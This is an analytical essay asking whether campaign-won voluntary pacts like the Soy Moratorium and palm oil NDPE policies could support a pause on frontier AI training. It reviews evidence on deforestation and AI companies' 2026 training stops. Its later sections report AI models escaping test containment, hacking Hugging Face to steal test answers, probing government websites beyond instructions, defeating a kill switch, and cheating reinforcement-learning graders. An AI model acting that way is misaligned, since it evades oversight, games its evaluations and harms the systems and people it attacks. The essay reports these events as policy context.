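# Whether a campaign-won voluntary industry pause could work for frontier AI

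## What were the soy and palm oil pacts, and what would be their equivalent in AI?

In a voluntary pact, companies agree to hold back from something when no law requires them to. Two of the best-known examples concern tropical forest. In the Soy Moratorium of 2006, the trading companies that buy most of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed to buy none from newly cleared land. From 2013, the big palm oil traders, one after another, adopted "No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation" (NDPE) policies, refusing oil from suppliers who clear forest, plant on peatland or mistreat workers and local people. In both cases, environmental groups had first embarrassed a famous consumer brand, which then pressured its suppliers.

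A similar campaign could press the companies that build the most capable AI models to pause training of more capable ones, for a set time or until they had met set conditions. Whether that could work depends a good deal on why the forest campaigns worked, and on whether anyone in the AI industry has a role like that of McDonald's, Nestlé and the commodity traders.

### Soy

Most people consume soy indirectly, by eating meat from animals fed on it. Farmers in the Amazon sold their beans to a few trading companies, which shipped them to Europe as animal feed, and McDonald's sold some of the chicken raised on it. Greenpeace investigated this trade for three years, according to IEMA's *Soya traders agree to a moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure* (2006), a news item from a British institute for environmental managers. In April 2006 Greenpeace published the results as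 *Eating up the Amazon*. The report blamed Cargill, Bunge and Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) for buying and financing soy from cleared forest, and European food companies for ignoring the problem. By Greenpeace's figures, those three traders controlled 60 percent of Brazilian soy production and more than three-quarters of the European industry that crushes soy for feed.

*Brazil's Beef and Soy Moratoria on Deforestation* (Rausch and Gibbs, 2022) describes what followed. Protesters went to McDonald's restaurants in Britain and, a few days later, to the port of Amsterdam, where a cargo of Cargill's Amazon soy was arriving. Within hours of the protests, McDonald's agreed to keep Amazon soy out of its European Chicken McNuggets. Cargill took longer. In May it disputed how much forest soy was destroying and promised only that its suppliers would obey the Forest Code, the Brazilian law on how much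 forest a landowner must keep. Greenpeace thought this was too little and moved its protests to Cargill's port at Santarém, on the Amazon. Meanwhile, McDonald's, which Greenpeace said was then the largest buyer of Cargill's Brazilian soy, led other European companies into a buyers' group that pressed the traders directly.

After two months of talks, the traders conceded, and their two trade associations announced that members would buy no soy from Amazon land cleared after the day of signing. Greenpeace dates this to 24 July 2006. Rausch and Gibbs give 24 June, but IEMA reported it as news on 25 July, so the later date is probably right. The first term was two years. McDonald's said at the time that it expected the pact to last longer if the traders had not yet done everything they had promised. The traders kept renewing it, with the Brazilian government taking part from 2008, and made it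 indefinite in 2016. Most of them left in January 2026, after the soy-growing state of Mato Grosso withdrew tax benefits from participating companies.

### Palm oil

In March 2010, after some years of campaigning on palm oil, Greenpeace released a video in which an office worker opens a KitKat and bites into an orangutan's finger. Nestlé, which makes KitKat, was buying palm oil from Sinar Mas, an Indonesian group that was clearing rainforest. Two months later, when the video had nearly 1.5 million views, Nestlé agreed to drop suppliers whose plantations had links to deforestation (Greenpeace, *Kit Kat maker drops suppliers who wreck orang-utan habitat*, 2010). Unilever and Kraft had also moved to end contracts with Sinar Mas. Greenpeace said its next target would be HSBC, which was lending to the group.

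A bigger target was Wilmar, a Singapore company that processed or traded more than 45 percent of the world's palm oil, by the estimate in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wilmar commits deforestation free palm oil* (2013). Greenpeace had been publicising Wilmar's links to forest destruction for seven years when the company gave in on 5 December 2013. Wilmar's *No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation Policy* (2013) applies to its own plantations and to every outside supplier, and commits Wilmar to cut off serious repeat violators. A few months later, Wilmar (2014) told government officials in the region that it was responding to its market, because at least 15 multinational consumer goods companies had made similar commitments. The same update shows how many other businesses one company's commitment could affect. More than 680 mills supplied Wilmar's refineries in Malaysia and Indonesia,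 while Wilmar itself owned fewer than 50 mills, and some mills bought fruit from over 200 growers.

In Greenpeace's *Palm Oil Giant Wilmar Makes Major Commitment to End Forest Destruction*, a campaigner challenged Cargill, Musim Mas and Sime Darby to follow Wilmar. Other companies followed. *NDPE Policies Cover 83% of Palm Oil Refineries; Implementation at 78%* (Ten Kate, Kuepper and Piotrowski, 2020) found that refiners with "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policies held 83 percent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia by April 2020, up from 74 percent in late 2017.

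The soy traders signed together and shared one monitoring system, so none of them had to go first, whereas palm oil companies pledged separately and the first to move took a risk. When Wilmar signed, the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, remarked that the company would prefer a level playing field with rival traders. AI developers watch each other at least as closely as palm oil traders do, and a campaign that needed one developer to stop alone would require a step that no soy trader had to take.

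### Why the pressure travelled

Both campaigns applied pressure along the same chain, from campaigner to consumer brand to trader to farmer. Greenpeace had little leverage over a soy farmer in Mato Grosso, who had no public brand to protect, but it could embarrass McDonald's. McDonald's could then threaten Cargill's sales, and Cargill could refuse the farmer's beans.

Four conditions seem to have made this possible:

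- Some buyers feared for their brands. McDonald's and Nestlé sell cheap, familiar things to people who can easily buy something else.
- Outsiders could see violations. A soy field stays put and usually covers tens or hundreds of hectares, and Brazil's space agency already published satellite data on forest loss. Cattle wander through two or three farms before slaughter, which Rausch and Gibbs count among the reasons why similar agreements on Brazilian beef did less well.
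- Restraint was cheap. Nobody had to grow less. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, put the stock of land that farmers had cleared before the cut-off date, and could still plant, at 9.7 to 15 million hectares. (The cut-off date is the day after which newly cleared land breaks the pact. The traders later moved it from 2006 to 2008.) Wilmar's policy likewise left growers free to plant on scrub and open land.
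- A few chokepoint firms stood in the middle. The traders who joined the soy pact bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy. In palm oil, a few dozen refiners sit between thousands of mills and the consumer goods industry, a shape that ten Kate and colleagues compare to an hourglass.

The later record brought out two more, which campaigners in 2006 had less reason to think about.

One condition is that holdouts, the companies or countries that carry on outside a pact, must not do much harm. The soy buyers outside the Moratorium were probably small. Holdouts were a bigger problem for palm oil. Indian refiners mostly had no NDPE policy, and the Indonesian government was creating a large home market for palm oil diesel without asking how refiners sourced their oil. Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026) reported that growers in Indonesia are still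 clearing forest for palm oil, although NDPE policies now cover most of the global trade. Still, a holdout who clears a hectare in Papua does not destroy the forest that others have protected in Borneo. A holdout in AI could build the system that everyone else had agreed not to build yet, so this condition may matter more in AI than it did in forestry.

The pact also needs a government that tolerates it. Brazil's federal government actively supported it for years. Then the state of Mato Grosso passed a law that made membership expensive, and Greenpeace's *The Amazon's best shield is cracking* (2026) treats that law as the trigger for the traders' exit. Only months earlier, European supermarkets had urged the traders to stay.

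### Who would play which part in AI

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text and other data, and then practice tasks, while software adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. This takes large data centres full of specialised chips. The chips and the time on them are called compute, which most developers buy or rent. Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centres and rent out compute. Google also owns DeepMind and designs its own chips. The developers' customers are individuals who use chatbots, and businesses and public bodies (called enterprise customers) that pay to use the models in their work or build them into their own products.

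A rough matching of roles looks like this.

| Part in the chain | Soy and palm oil | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does what campaigners object to | Farmer or plantation company that clears forest | Developer that trains a more capable model |
| Supplies the means | Sellers of machinery and seed; lenders | Chip makers, cloud companies, investors |
| Buys in bulk and sells on | Trader or refiner | Software companies that build on models; cloud companies that resell them |
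| Has a famous name to protect | McDonald's, Nestlé | Well-known enterprise customers; the developers themselves |

AI developers are the easiest party to match, since they correspond to the growers. Campaigners objected to growers clearing new land, and in AI they would object to developers training more capable models. An AI pact would also have a cut-off date. Developers could keep selling models that already existed, as growers could keep selling soy from old fields, but training a more capable model after that date would break the pact.

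Farmers were numerous and anonymous, however, while frontier developers are few, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is a household name. Campaigners could therefore target developers directly instead of going through brands and traders, but this changes what they are asking for. McDonald's could change what its chickens ate and keep selling chicken, and Nestlé could buy palm oil from other suppliers. Even the soy farmers mostly lost little. Rausch and Gibbs argue that much of the cost fell on would-be deforesters outside the soy business, who could no longer clear forest and sell the land for soy at the same profit. A developer that pauses gives up its own next product and has no obvious way to pass the cost on.

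Chip and cloud companies are few enough to count as chokepoint firms, but they sell to AI developers, whereas Cargill bought crops from farmers. Nvidia is more like a dealer that sells farmers tractors. The difference matters because a trader that refused soybeans from cleared land could buy other soybeans, while a chip maker that refuses a developer loses a sale unless another buyer wants the chips.

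The soy pact offers some precedent for pressure from suppliers and lenders. Soy traders had leverage over Amazon farmers partly because they often lent them money, or sold them supplies on credit and took payment in soy at harvest. Banco do Brasil, which channeled a very large share of the country's farm finance, joined the pact in 2010. Cloud companies are probably the closest equivalent to the traders, since they both rent compute to developers and sell some developers' models to businesses.

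Enterprise customers are harder to match to a role in the soy supply chain. A bank that uses a model to answer questions from the public has a reputation to protect, as McDonald's did, but it may buy directly from the developer rather than through a trader. A little-known software company that builds the same model into a product for thousands of other firms is more like Cargill. A brand campaign could put pressure on a developer through its customers if large, well-known ones provide much of its income. But if most of the income comes from small accounts and private users, the campaign may have no customer comparable to McDonald's to target.

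An AI pact would also have to specify what customers refuse to buy. McDonald's objected to something in the product it was buying. A company that pays for today's model is buying something a pause would not affect, but its payments help fund the next model, which a pause would aim to stop. The customer could therefore refuse only models trained after the cut-off date, or it could refuse all business with any developer that trains one. The soy traders did something like the second, putting farms that planted soy on newly cleared land on a shared blacklist. Rausch and colleagues think any successor to the pact should also judge whole properties, because otherwise farmers can split their crop and sell the compliant part to careful buyers. A developer could similarly sell its old model to careful customers and its new one to others.

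### A pause, pacing and a safety pledge

People in this debate tend to confuse three promises. A pause stops the training of more capable models. Pacing, which AI company leaders endorsed in September 2026, slows models' improvement without stopping it. A safety pledge covers how a company builds, tests or releases its models. For example, a company might promise to check each new model for dangerous abilities before release, and it could keep that promise while training new models as fast as it liked.

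Greenpeace faced a version of this choice. In May 2006 Cargill offered to hold its soy suppliers to the Forest Code, which was close to a safety pledge because it would have let them keep clearing forest within the law. The palm oil counterpart was the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, a certification body that companies including Wilmar had been hiding behind for years, according to a Greenpeace campaigner. In both trades the campaigners held out for a fixed line instead.

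The pacts still fell short of a pause, because soy farmers and palm oil companies kept planting more on land that had already been cleared. A halt to training more capable models would be more restrictive, unless developers could keep expanding their use of existing models and earning from them, as the growers did with cleared land. Pacing development may come closer to what the pacts cost the traders, but it lacks a fixed limit like the ban on clearing forest. Satellite images show whether a forest is standing, whereas people would have to agree on how to measure a model's improvement, and on how much is too much, before they could say it had improved too fast.

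## Did the pacts work, and what made them work?

The Soy Moratorium almost certainly changed where farmers planted soy, and it probably saved a good deal of forest, though estimates of how much differ nearly eightfold. The palm oil pledges have a weaker record. Companies mostly kept them, but the best study so far found that growers outside the pledges reduced their forest clearing by about as much.

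### How much forest the soy pact saved

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) examined what new soy fields had replaced. In the two years before the pact, nearly 30 percent of the new soy area in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1 percent, although farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy in the meantime.

So farmers largely did what the traders asked, but we can't tell from this how much forest survived as a result. A soy farmer might buy a rancher's old pasture, for example, and the rancher might spend the money on clearing forest further out. Clearing of every kind was also falling steeply in those years, a decline that began before the pact.

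To measure the effect, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the pact. Robert Heilmayr, an environmental economist, and three colleagues tried this in 2020, and Rausch and colleagues rely on their result. Heilmayr's group made use of two limits on the pact. It covered the Amazon rainforest but not the Cerrado, the savanna next to it, and it covered soy but no other use of the land. They proceeded roughly like this:

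1. They laid a grid of points over the region on both sides of the border between rainforest and savanna. For about 280,000 points that had started out as forest, they used satellite data to find whether and when someone cleared them between 2002 and 2016.
2. Within the Amazon, they compared land suited to soy with land that was not. After 2006, the yearly rate of clearing fell by 0.98 percentage points more on the soy land. Some of that could have had nothing to do with the pact. A drop in soy prices, say, would discourage people from clearing soy land anywhere.
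3. They therefore repeated the comparison in the Cerrado, where farmers faced similar prices but no pact. There, clearing fell by 0.42 points more on the soy land.
4. They credited the pact with the Amazon's extra fall beyond the Cerrado's. Simple subtraction gives about 0.56 points. Their full model, which estimates everything together and allows for differences between places and years, gives 0.66, with a margin of error of 0.32 either way.

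The 0.66-point reduction is large, since people were clearing only about 1.1 percent of this land a year by the end of the period. Adding it back to the actual rates gives an estimate of clearing over the decade without the pact. By that estimate, the pact cut clearing by 35 ± 16 percent and saved 1.8 ± 0.9 million hectares.

This is the source of the 35 percent in recent news reports. Rausch and colleagues repeat the figure in their 2026 article in *Science* but did not remeasure it. It applies only to forest suited to soy along the Amazon's southern and eastern edge, and even there the pact accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in clearing between 2002 and 2016.

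Gollnow, Cammelli and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps in adoption and implementation limit the current and potential effectiveness*, traced traders' purchases back to where the soy grew and found that the pact cut direct clearing for soy by 57 percent between 2006 and 2015. This percentage is higher than the 35 percent above, but the area saved is much smaller because farmers turned only a small part of the cleared forest straight into soy fields. In its announcement of the study, the University of Cambridge put the saving at 2,300 square kilometres (230,000 hectares), or 1.6 percent of clearing in the Brazilian Amazon.

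The two groups' estimates probably differ mainly because they counted different things. Gollnow's group counted forest that became soy, while Heilmayr's counted all clearing on land where soy could grow, including clearing by speculators who hoped to sell to soy farmers later. The pact plausibly deterred these speculators, but the direct evidence is thin. When Heilmayr's group looked only at forest that had not become soy by 2017, they found a relative decline in clearing that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The smaller estimate seems fairly safe, but the credibility of the larger one depends on how much the pact deterred people who were not growing soy.

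The same doubt applies to the forecast of how much extra land will be cleared because of the pact's end. Rausch and colleagues' central estimate is 1.4 million hectares over the next decade, with a range of roughly 0.7 to 2.1 million. They extrapolated from the 2020 result, so their forecast doesn't independently confirm it, and two of them also worked on the earlier study. WWF-Switzerland helped fund the new study, and the Brazilian branches of WWF and Greenpeace belonged to the group that ran the pact and are now defending it in court.

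It is also too early to check the forecast against events. By July 2026 the pact's website no longer listed any companies as signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). But most of the companies that left still have their own public pledges to reduce deforestation, and if those pledges have any effect, the loss could be smaller than forecast. It could also be larger, because the projection leaves out the Amazon's growing biofuel industry.

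### Was it really the pact?

An obvious objection is that the Brazilian government was cracking down on deforestation at the same time. From 2004 it created reserves, raised penalties and stepped up enforcement. It later published a blacklist of the municipalities with the worst clearing and restricted credit for farmers who broke the forest rules.

Heilmayr's comparison accounts for most of this. The federal plan applied across the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that includes part of the Cerrado. The main comparison used only land inside that region, so tougher policing should have shown up on both sides of the border between the rainforest and the Cerrado. The group also tested separately for the credit restrictions and the blacklist, and the pact's effect remained. A policy that affected only soy land in the rainforest could still have skewed the result, but they found no sign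 of one.

Another objection is that a farmer could clear forest illegally and still comply. The pact covered only the fields where soy grew, so a farmer could clear another patch for cattle and go on selling soy from an old field. In Mato Grosso, Gibbs and colleagues counted at least 627 soy farms that had illegally cleared forest since the pact began, while the traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the pact. Gibbs and colleagues take this as a sign that farmers respected the pact more than the law. They may be right, but the pact was also less restrictive than the law.

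The 2020 study provides a better reply. Heilmayr's group found that clearing for other purposes did not rise on soy farms in the Amazon compared with soy farms in the Cerrado, as it would have if farmers had used the loophole to get round the pact. Total clearing on the Amazon farms fell. Farmers did clear forest for other uses, but apparently no more than they would have without the pact.

Compliance with the pact itself may have slipped later. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* reports that in 2018 farmers grew soy on 882 square kilometres cleared after the cut-off date, and that this soy could reach the market through traders who bought through middlemen.

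Even honest compliance can push clearing elsewhere, which researchers call leakage. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, estimated leakage with a model of world farm trade. In their simulation, the pact saved 409,000 hectares of Amazon forest between 2011 and 2016, but extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 53 percent of that. Leakage abroad was only about 3 percent, mainly because American farmers replaced the missing soy on land they already farmed.

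Heilmayr's group had used satellite data to look for leakage just across the border in the Cerrado. They found it in Mato Grosso but not along the border as a whole, and their method could not detect effects further away. A forest campaigner could still call the result a success after losing about half of the benefit. The same loss could be much harder to accept for an AI pause if the work that moved elsewhere included the most dangerous model.

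### Palm oil

The palm oil companies' NDPE policies are harder to test. They have no common starting date or mapped boundary, and a plantation may sell to several mills, each of which may sell to several refiners.

Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to measure whether the pacts worked, in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance*. They assembled data on 2,644 Indonesian plantation concessions (areas that the government has licensed for planting), 1,222 mills and the companies that own or buy from them. They then compared concessions whose mills belonged to companies with a no-deforestation pledge to those whose mills belonged to companies without one.

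| Forest cleared for palm oil, percent a year | 2001–2012 | 2018–2020 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 328 concessions with a pledge | 7.10 | 0.48 | −6.63 |
| 164 concessions without | 7.12 | 0.62 | −6.50 |

The first row shows a large fall with the pledges, and the second shows nearly the same fall without them. The difference is 0.12 points, well within the range of chance. The effect was also not significant when concessions were grouped by who bought the oil instead of who owned the mill. That result is less reliable, because only 27 concessions had no pledge and the two groups' trends already differed before the pledges.

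Stigler and colleagues suggest three reasons why growers stopped clearing forest whether or not they were under a pledge. Little forest was left, covering only about a tenth of the land in either group by 2012. Palm oil prices were low. The Indonesian government also halted new concessions in primary forest and on peatland in 2011, and new palm oil permits in 2018.

This doesn't prove that the pledges were useless. Growers not covered by a pledge may also have avoided clearing forest so as not to lose future customers. This is quite possible because a refiner buying from a given mill one year had only a 47 percent chance of still buying from it the next. Some growers in the "without" group may also have supplied pledged companies before the data on these links begin in 2018. The margin of error is also wide enough that the study could have missed an effect about as large as the soy pact's.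 Stigler said in UC Santa Barbara's *Declines in deforestation aren't driven by corporate sustainability pledges* that the pledges might do more when prices rise and growers want new land.

Earlier evidence had looked more encouraging. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI 2022) announced that exporters with pledges had 30 percent less deforestation risk per tonne than their competitors. Heilmayr, who also worked on palm oil, called this the first clear evidence of a link. But a company can lower its risk by buying from old plantations, which saves no forest if somebody else buys from the new ones. Four years later, Heilmayr co-authored the study that found no added effect.

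Studies of narrower questions suggest the same. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* found that certification reduced clearing on certified plantations, but most of these were older and had little forest left. Trase, a project that maps commodity trade, reports no significant difference in average clearing between villages inside the buying areas of pledged mills and those outside. The forests now most at risk are in Indonesian Borneo and Papua, and the pledges that cover them are mostly weak, according to *How well does the implementation of corporate zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia align*.

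The evidence that the pact caused a change is thus much weaker for palm oil than for soy. In Brazil, studies have measured an effect but dispute its size. In Indonesia, compliance was good, but no effect has been measured. An AI developer could likewise keep a promise to pause without changing its plans, if it made the promise when it lacked the chips or money to train a bigger model anyway. A campaign that counted signatures and checked compliance would treat this as a success.

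### Where some of the conditions were missing

The Cerrado also grows soy and can be monitored by satellite just as well. By 2022, seven companies with about two-thirds of the Cerrado's soy market had pledged to end deforestation but had not carried this out along their whole supply chains, according to Mongabay's *To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022). Between 2007 and 2013, when new soy in the Amazon had almost stopped replacing forest, 11 to 23 percent of each year's new soy in the Cerrado replaced native vegetation. In the fastest-growing part, the figure was nearly 40 percent. Gollnow and colleagues estimate that if the companies had enforced their Cerrado pledges as well as the Amazon pact, they could have cut clearing for soy there by 46 percent. Rausch and Gibbs say talks on a Cerrado pact stalled because the buyers are a more mixed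 group, including smaller local firms, and because a ban on clearing would take away a legal right from farmers, since the law lets a Cerrado landowner clear up to 80 percent of a property, against 20 percent in the Amazon. The frontier districts also had much less spare cleared land.

The Amazon cattle agreements had other weaknesses. In 2009 Greenpeace ran much the same campaign against beef as it had against soy, and the four largest meatpackers signed. Federal prosecutors pressed many others into similar agreements, but they joined one at a time over more than a decade, and each had to monitor its own suppliers. Only about a quarter of ranchers sold directly to a slaughterhouse, so a rancher with newly cleared land could sell cattle through a ranch that complied. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by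 leakage*, found no average effect on the forest around the participating slaughterhouses by the end of 2014. The agreements reduced clearing by about 6 percent on ranches that had joined the public land registry early, but clearing rose by a matching amount on ranches that registered later. Rausch and Gibbs cite a more recent study that found less clearing for pasture where the biggest meatpackers dominated the market. They also note that a slaughterhouse faced essentially no penalty for violating its agreement, and in 2017 Greenpeace gave up on its own agreement because the meatpackers were not complying.

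Cerrado soy and the cattle trade each lacked several conditions at once, so comparing them with Amazon soy can't show which condition mattered most. It does show that some conditions weren't enough. Beef had a famous campaign, large companies in the middle of the supply chain and plenty of cleared land. Cerrado soy had big buyers with public pledges and a crop that is easy to monitor. Of the three, only Amazon soy, under its pact, had nearly all buyers refusing the same farms at the same time, based on one shared list.

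Pressure from exposed buyers also seems to have mattered. *Complex relationships between soybean trade destination and tropical deforestation* reports that clearing stayed high in Brazilian municipalities that grew less soy and did not grow it for foreign markets. This correlation may have another cause, since these municipalities also tend to lie on the frontier, where there is more forest to clear. But it fits the cattle case, where Brazilians eat most of the beef and European brands have less influence.

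The best evidence about any single condition comes from inside the Amazon, because traders monitored only some areas and only some farms were in the public land registry. Heilmayr's group compared places with and without monitoring and registration in Mato Grosso and neighbouring Pará. Where a farm was neither monitored nor registered, the pact had no detectable effect. Where it was both, yearly clearing fell by 1.53 percentage points, more than twice the average effect. Registration alone had no measurable effect where the pact did not apply.

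The threat of losing buyers worked only where someone could trace cleared land to a particular farm, and the traders depended on the government for much of the information needed to do this. For AI, this favours a joint agreement with shared checks over separate company promises, even if the promises are easier to win.

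## Have AI companies ever held back under pressure?

AI companies have given way to pressure several times since 2018. Usually a company gave up one contract or product and lost little by doing so. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and stopped some of their training for weeks at a time, and the heads of the biggest developers said publicly that progress should slow down. None of this was an industry-wide pause, and frontier developers have never agreed with each other to stop training more capable models.

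### Before 2026

Google's staff won the first big concession. Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees learned of this in 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

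Google's staff got what they asked for within months, but the Pentagon carried on with Maven, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work. In February 2025 Google dropped its broader promise about weapons after less than seven years, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

Within four days in June 2020, IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon stopped offering its face recognition software to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departents until a national law regulated it. Amazon later extended its halt indefinitely. The police killing of George Floyd had set off protests across the United States, and researchers and civil rights groups had been arguing for two years that face recognition made more mistakes on darker-skinned people and that police should not use it.

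The face recognition pause looks more like the Soy Moratorium, since rivals acted at the same time and the restraint lasted. But the companies gave up very little. Microsoft said it was not selling face recognition to American police departments anyway. The three companies also did not control the supply, because police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, and did.

The best-known request for an actual pause was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. It asked all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. No developer stopped in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that April that the company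 was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so it could perhaps have promised a short pause without changing its plans much.

In 2023, the companies did make voluntary safety commitments, such as testing models before release. Seven signed on with the Biden administration in July, and eight more joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

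### The staff letter

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. It warned that AI might be getting close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors.

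On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that some of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. They had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and told the police before OpenAI realised its own test had caused it.

A week later, staff at the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of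 the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of one later.

The signatories did not agree on much beyond this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of the comments they left on the website. A Google employee thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanism themselves before the government stepped in.

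The 2026 letter put much less pressure on employers than the Maven letter had. Google's staff had asked their own boss for something he could do, whereas the 2026 signatories wrote to the government, and several of the bosses signed too. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. A company can easily endorse a request for someone else to act, but the letter did put senior people at rival companies on record as saying that a slowdown might become necessary.

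### The training stops

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two training stops.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | How long | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking |
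| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some hacking tests | Several weeks for the training, most of which had resumed by the announcement | Claude models had got into real computer systems without permission |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | No date given; until it had "additional safeguards" | A model had escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September |
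| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident; a higher standard of security and alignment |

After pretraining on text and other data, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and software rewards it for success. Developers suspect that some models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, because a model can earn the reward by breaking into the system that marks its work.

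Much of the companies' work continued during the August stops. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was still doing smaller training runs to check its safeguards, and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that other research and work on customer products continued. Anthropic stopped only some of the exercises that its unreleased models practised on. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the two companies were taking precautions "but neither is stopping".

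OpenAI and Anthropic stopped without an agreement between them. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a report arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. It disclosed only at the end of the month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and the coverage that followed, that it had halted some training after the incidents it reported in July. The two stops may well have overlapped, but if so, it was because both companies had had similar accidents, and the public found out afterwards. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the stops but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

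OpenAI's second stop sounded broader. On a Friday in late September, the company disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models and expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The government websites may not have been the main reason. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI, in its own incident report, tied the stop to a separate incident five days earlier, in which a model escaped and the kill switch failed. The following Monday, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model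 over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Anthropic's November delay is the closest of the four to what a pause campaign would ask for, because it postponed a whole new model instead of interrupting part of the work on an existing one. But the company set the length and conditions itself, and when Amodei announced the delay, he still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

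The government had also held models back that summer. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were restricting who could use finished models, which is different from stopping a company from training the next one. Still, the companies had recently seen that the government could force them to hold models back.

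### The September consensus and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought the 2023 proposal made little sense because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous behaviour by studying them. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

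He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Only the first was a promise by Anthropic. The second resembles a voluntary pact, but Amodei thought parts of it would need government support to be legal. Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued several developers, alleging that their leaders' public statements already amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

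Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that three other AI leaders endorsed Amodei's post the same day. Amodei posted at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of the summer's calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

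The four men had not said how fast was too fast, who would measure it or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman accepted the proposal for outside evaluators and said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law before working on safety. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who opposed a slowdown, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they really wanted regulation that suited them, or were putting on a show before the elections. OpenAI's stop two weeks later was a partial answer, but it was prompted by a new accident rather than an agreed speed limit.

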